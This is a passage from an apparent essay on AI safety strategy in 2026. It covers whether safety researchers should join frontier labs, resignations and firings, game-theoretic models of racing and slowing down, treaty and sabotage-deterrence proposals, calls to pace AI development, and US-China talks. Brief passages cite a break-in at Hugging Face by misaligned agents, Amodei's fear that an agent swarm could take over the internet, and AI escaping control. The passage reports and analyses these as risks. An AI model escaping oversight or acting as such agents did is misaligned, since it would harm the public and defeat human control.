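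Wei Dai, a veteran of the online discussions in which the field began, prefers a simpler explanation, that people are very bad at strategy and philosophy, including those who never joined a company. His example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he says planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo replied that this plan at least began with theory, so it could fail without doing much harm. If Wei Dai is right, resigning doesn't improve anyone's judgement. But bad judgement is itself a reason to prefer work that does little harm when it fails. A mistaken engineer at the frontier may speed up everyone else, which is worse than the years a mistaken theorist wastes.

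Another possibility is that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe. Any group that drew attention to both problems would then have seen more progress on capability, whatever its members' motives. Ngo could still say that the members should have noticed this sooner.

Many readers also think the world is better off with Anthropic in it. The company has done serious alignment research, probably more than another company would have done in its place, and its leaders fear losing control of AI. Ngo gives it credit for holding back its first chatbot, though one reader observed that releasing first might have given Anthropic the public standing that OpenAI gained from ChatGPT. But Ngo worries that Anthropic's staff reason in a circle. In his view, they think the world is safer with Anthropic ahead because they are the responsible ones, so they will be reluctant to give up that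 lead for a pause, when responsibility would matter most.

### Choosing for many people at once

Ngo recommends that people choose as if they were deciding for many others as well as themselves. His reasons include that others may copy the decision, that people with similar beliefs tend to reach similar conclusions anyway, and that underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it. He thinks people who followed this rule would rarely join an organisation they considered unethical in order to limit its harm. He admits that the rule is blunt and may sometimes lose something valuable.

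In the example of the 100 researchers, the rule replaces "What happens if I refuse?" with "What happens if we all refuse?" If there are 20 substitutes, the company loses 81 researchers' worth of work, and refusing looks effective. If there are 500 substitutes, none of whom worries about extinction, the company loses only five researchers' worth of work, but it also loses every careful person it might have had. One of Ngo's critics used the rule this way to argue that worried people should join. The rule corrects the mistake of treating everybody else's decision as fixed, but the answer still depends on how many substitutes there are and what they are like.

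Ngo adds that people should say publicly which beliefs their decision depends on, and admit it when one of them proves false. He argues that if Amodei had said publicly that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, its staff and supporters could have responded when it did. Before accepting a job, a researcher could do the same on a smaller scale by telling friends outside the company what would make her leave. She may still break the promise, but she will have to explain herself to people the company doesn't pay.

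The disadvantages of refusing can be easy to miss in this advice. In early 2023, Kulveit's group thought of several ways to make language models more capable and published none of them. It got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since improved. Kulveit contrasts this with Daniel Kokotajlo, who became widely admired for leaving OpenAI and warning the public. Someone with even better judgement who never joined would have had trouble getting noticed at all. Ngo concedes that people listen to him partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

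### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September set off a public argument about the danger from AI. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that his statement was viewed 104 million times within a day. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". He then left the industry altogether, according to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, an alignment scientist who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

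Coxon and Hubinger may both have chosen well, because they had different jobs. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns most of its abilities from huge amounts of data. Hubinger works on keeping models under control. Even Marks thinks that accelerating a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best option for someone who wants to improve the world. He would rather they join outside evaluators, government institutes or the companies' safety teams.

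Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, wants safety-minded people to leave the frontier companies. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. In it, he admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He was struck by what Coxon told Time magazine about colleagues who had resigned themselves to the race and just tried to make their own part of it safe. He thinks the companies' safety work does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He also rejects the argument that each company or country must win the race so that a worse one doesn't.

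Bengio says he doesn't judge those who stay at AI companies, since they have far more information and resources than the public. He has an interest in their choice because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and would like some of them to join it. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero has no shareholders, but it is still building AI, and its methods could someday make other people's systems more powerful, as happened with human feedback.

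His appeal does draw attention to what else the researcher could do, which the substitution argument leaves out. Suppose her safety research is worth one unit at the company but only a third of a unit at a nonprofit, which has fewer chips. If the nonprofit cannot find anyone else to do the work, she adds 0.33 of a unit there. If a substitute at the company would do 95% of the same work, she adds 0.05 by staying. She adds the full unit, before subtracting any harm, only if the company's research would not happen without her. So the more of her work a substitute at the company would do, the stronger her reason to go elsewhere.

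What insiders can do also depends on whether the company keeps them. By 2 October, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) had reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the company said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three disputed this. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company told Korbak the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before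 sharing anything.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information it means. A company needs to protect its secrets, including some that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But if staff don't know which conversations with an outside evaluator could get them fired, they will tell evaluators less. The three researchers said they feared their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement. For someone deciding whether to join a safety team, the rules on talking to outsiders therefore matter as much as the team's budget, and she can ask to see them before signing.

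Irving, who did much to bring language models to DeepMind, later left for the UK's AI Security Institute. He explained that safety work at companies makes AI safer but also speeds it up. He thought the arguments for doing it were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Moving let him use what he had learned without adding to a company's lead, though it didn't settle whether the work had been worth doing.

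Political realists would notice that most of these people decided alone. One resignation does a company little harm beyond some embarrassment, but in the first example, 100 researchers who quit together could deprive it of 81 researchers' worth of work. They could ask for something in return for staying, such as a right for outside evaluators to publish what they find. This bargaining power will shrink every year if Marks is right about AI taking over the research, so staff who mean to use it have little reason to wait.

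## Racing, slowing down and agreements between rivals

The best-known realist argument about AI is that if we stop, a less careful rival will win. Companies and governments make this argument, and a researcher who joins an AI company because someone else would take the job is making a smaller version of it. The argument is sometimes right, depending on how much winning is worth and what the rival would do if we stopped. People who repeat it seldom say what they believe about either.

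A project started to beat a rival can also continue after the rival no longer seems to be a threat. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed.

### Two games

Imagine that the United States and China each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same with the roles swapped.

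| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 in the first game, 3 in the second | 1 |

In the first game, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival doesn't race and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does. Both sides therefore race and get 1, though each would have got 4 if neither had raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

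In the second game, the winner is also exposed to the danger from the AI it builds. If that danger lowers the value of racing while the rival slows to 3, each side does best when both slow down, though each would still rather race than be the only one to slow. If the rival slows with probability p, slowing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so slowing is better when p is above one half.

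The more dangerous racing is, the less a side needs to trust its rival for slowing to be the better choice. If racing alone is worth only 2, slowing is better when p is above one third. If a race between both sides would kill everyone, it is worth 0, the same as slowing alone, and slowing is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will slow too. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone therefore don't think a rival would gain anything by winning the race.

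The value of winning also depends on how AI progresses. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens, and after a sudden leap the leader might take over everything. Either prospect makes winning more attractive to anyone who thinks AI will be controllable. A campaigner who tells ministers that superintelligence could topple governments in hours may therefore convince them that they need to get it first.

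Rob Wiblin, interviewing Buterin, pointed out that a one in a thousand chance of a terrible outcome from AI would favour going faster, but that going faster would be crazy if the chance were one in two. Both put it at about 10%, and Wiblin thought it was really unclear what to do at that level of risk.

Inspections can change the first game even if nobody's view of the danger changes. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a secret race early enough for the other side to start racing too. Cheating on a rival who slows is then worth 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d, which is less than the 4 from keeping the agreement once d is above one quarter. So even fairly poor inspections could make an agreement worth keeping, provided each side expects the other to keep it. The agreement doesn't need perfect verification, which critics often and rightly say is impossible.

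### A lead, a threat or a treaty

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei argued that even a substantial slowdown could not work, because authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if democracies stopped. He preferred to deny those countries advanced chips, which would give democracies a lead they could use to build AI more carefully. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling China the country most likely to overtake the United States and saying "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He ranked AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments.

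He assumes that whoever first builds very powerful AI can dominate everyone else, and that chips determine who gets there first. He has several goals rather than one quantity to maximise: cures for diseases, protection from tyranny and a low risk of catastrophe. He expects a democratic lead to help with all of them.

But the size of a lead limits how long the leader can safely slow down. By September he thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If democracies were eight months ahead of China, they could slow down by eight months without falling behind, but any further delay would require China to slow down too. Export controls might force China to slow down, but they also give its government a reason to doubt that the United States would honour a deal.

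*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states restrain one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could disarm it or escape control. The threatened state would sabotage the project first, with cyberattacks or, if those failed, by bombing the data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already roughly describes the situation. To make it more stable, they want states to spell out how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities. They also want to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists.

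Their plan assumes that the great powers can see and damage one another's projects, and that each cares most about its own survival. It aims at a stable balance rather than the greatest total welfare. In the first game, sabotage can deter racing as inspection does, because a one-in-four chance of being stopped removes the advantage of racing alone. Knowing when to strike is difficult because nobody can say which training run will produce a superintelligence, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. A state that waits for proof may act too late, and one that strikes early may start a war over an ordinary data centre. If both sides advance at the same speed, neither may feel threatened enough to stop the other, and the danger of losing control of AI keeps growing.

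The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a treaty. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and let inspectors monitor it. People could keep using existing AI systems.

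The draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise the cap would soon do little to limit AI capabilities. If better software halved the computing needed each year, then after five years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what originally took 3.2 × 10²⁵. The research ban would be harder to verify than the cap, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find out what researchers are working on.

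Scher and colleagues come closest to maxipok, because they put avoiding catastrophe ahead of the benefits of faster progress. Their use of the word "premature" leaves room to build superintelligence later. They assume that the two strongest states could bring the others along, and they admit that the political will does not exist yet. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* makes a simpler proposal, that the two countries limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Existing data centres could still train stronger models, but satellites can see construction sites, and the limit would not require a ban on research.

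All three strategies need a way to find out what is happening in a rival's data centres. Amodei's strategy needs it for judging how big the lead is, the strategy proposed by Hendrycks and his co-authors needs it for judging when to threaten, and a treaty can't work without it. Someone unsure which strategy is best therefore still has a good reason to support work on verification, as long as the tools don't mainly help one side pick targets.

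### The calls to slow down

The AI company staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026 asked for tools that can slow automated model development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August, including Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September, Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quoted Pachocki's view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

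A few days later, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would attempt. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

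His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction.

The White House responded with a voluntary accord. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes promises from six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

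On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that his proposal would give the government power to block training or releases, and would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Amodei still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

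The waiting period would matter most if AI research became very fast. With a 75-day wait, a company that needs four months to build each model would take six and a half months, about 60% longer. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would make each model take three and a half times as long. Nobody could complete more than four to six rounds a year, however fast the research became. But a waiting period alone would not limit the size of each improvement.

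In a memo published the same day, OpenAI's Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further in one respect by calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks had by then passed since Amodei's first essay without a new law.

### Sacks and the antitrust suit

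David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies use regulation to keep out smaller competitors. He objected that big companies can absorb fixed costs that would put the makers of small custom models out of business. He has a point about audits, since a $5 million audit would cost a company that earns $50 billion 0.01% of its revenue, and a start-up that earns $10 million half of its revenue. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California did, but then they must accept any risk from smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

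The charge applies less well to the waiting period, though much depends on how lawmakers write the rule. If only the company that sets a new record has to wait, a leader with a three-month advantage loses most of it. If every company has to wait when it reaches the same level, they all lose the same time and the leader stays ahead. Anthropic's position on this detail would be better evidence of its motives than Amodei's essays.

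Sacks was less careful in September. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated".

The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Antitrust law deliberately stops competitors from cooperating at their customers' expense. Two airlines would both earn more if they agreed to keep fares high, so the law forbids such deals to protect passengers. An agreement to improve AI more slowly also leaves customers with worse products, but they gain from it if the race might kill them. Judges are badly placed to assess that risk. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that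 companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. A law that imposed the same pace on everyone would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies could obey it without making a deal with one another.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whether or not its rivals paused too. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a weaker one, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on. This closely matches the race argument, which Anthropic had gained much of its reputation by resisting.

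In June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call openly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, and by November it was slowing down slightly on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It would also try waiting 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones. The proposed law would require a wait four to six times as long. This roughly matches the first game's prediction that a company will accept a long delay if its rivals must accept it too, but only a short one alone. Anthropic now mostly chooses how long to wait as it goes along, whereas its 2023 promise had no time limit.

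Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He also admits that the company's strategy of setting an example works better when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. This supports Ngo's worry that its staff will be reluctant to give up their lead when it matters most.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced limits what anyone may train. China's commerce ministry said in September that the first dialogue on AI had taken place during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while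 the Chinese text says "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is just Trump's name for AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who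 would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

A warning channel is useful if an AI system escapes, but neither government can use it to verify that the other has slowed down. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their nuclear hotline in June 1963. That August they and Britain signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect one another's explosions. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. Today's AI talks have produced something like the hotline. A limit on training would need the kind of inspections that negotiators could not agree on in 1963, though data centres are at least easier to find than a small underground explosion.

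The talks weaken the claim that China would never discuss AI risk, but they don't yet show that it would accept a limit. Trump's reluctance gives Beijing reason to doubt that Washington would accept one either.

### Caution or self-interest

The timing of Anthropic's warnings looks suspicious. *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, in Scientific American, notes that the company called for a pause mechanism in June, days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Lotz notes that the November essay appeared less than two weeks after the shares began trading. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf observes that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning. Karpf adds in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough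 to delay the share sale.

Companies that are behind have a selfish reason to call for a slowdown too, because it gives them time to catch up. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, the same month he founded a company to build them. A public call to slow down is therefore weak evidence of sincerity.

Giving something up is better evidence of sincerity. Suppose a sincere company would delay a model by six weeks 60% of the time, and a purely selfish one would do so 20% of the time, perhaps to fix its security. News of such a delay should raise an undecided listener's confidence in the company's sincerity from 50% to 75%. The listener has to allow for the report of the delay having come from Anthropic. Embedded evaluators could confirm the delay if the company let them publish what they found.

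There are also reasons to think many of these people have simply become more frightened. The incidents and the faster progress came before the calls, and people in very different positions reached similar conclusions. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Most of those employees would lose money if their companies stopped. The executives may also be convinced of the danger and still favour the version of caution that harms their own company least.

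A realist in Rochau's tradition would not be surprised by mixed motives, and would expect an agreement to last longer if it served the interests of those who signed it. Signatories have less reason to comply when it doesn't. Karpf argues that supervisors who work inside banks have influence because a government can punish the bank, whereas evaluators invited by an AI company cannot punish the company. Anthropic and OpenAI could make their support for rules more credible by backing penalties that would hurt them and by continuing to back the rules after falling behind. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, as calls for restrictions on AI grow. If Congress takes up a bill, the companies' lobbyists will have to say which clauses they want removed.
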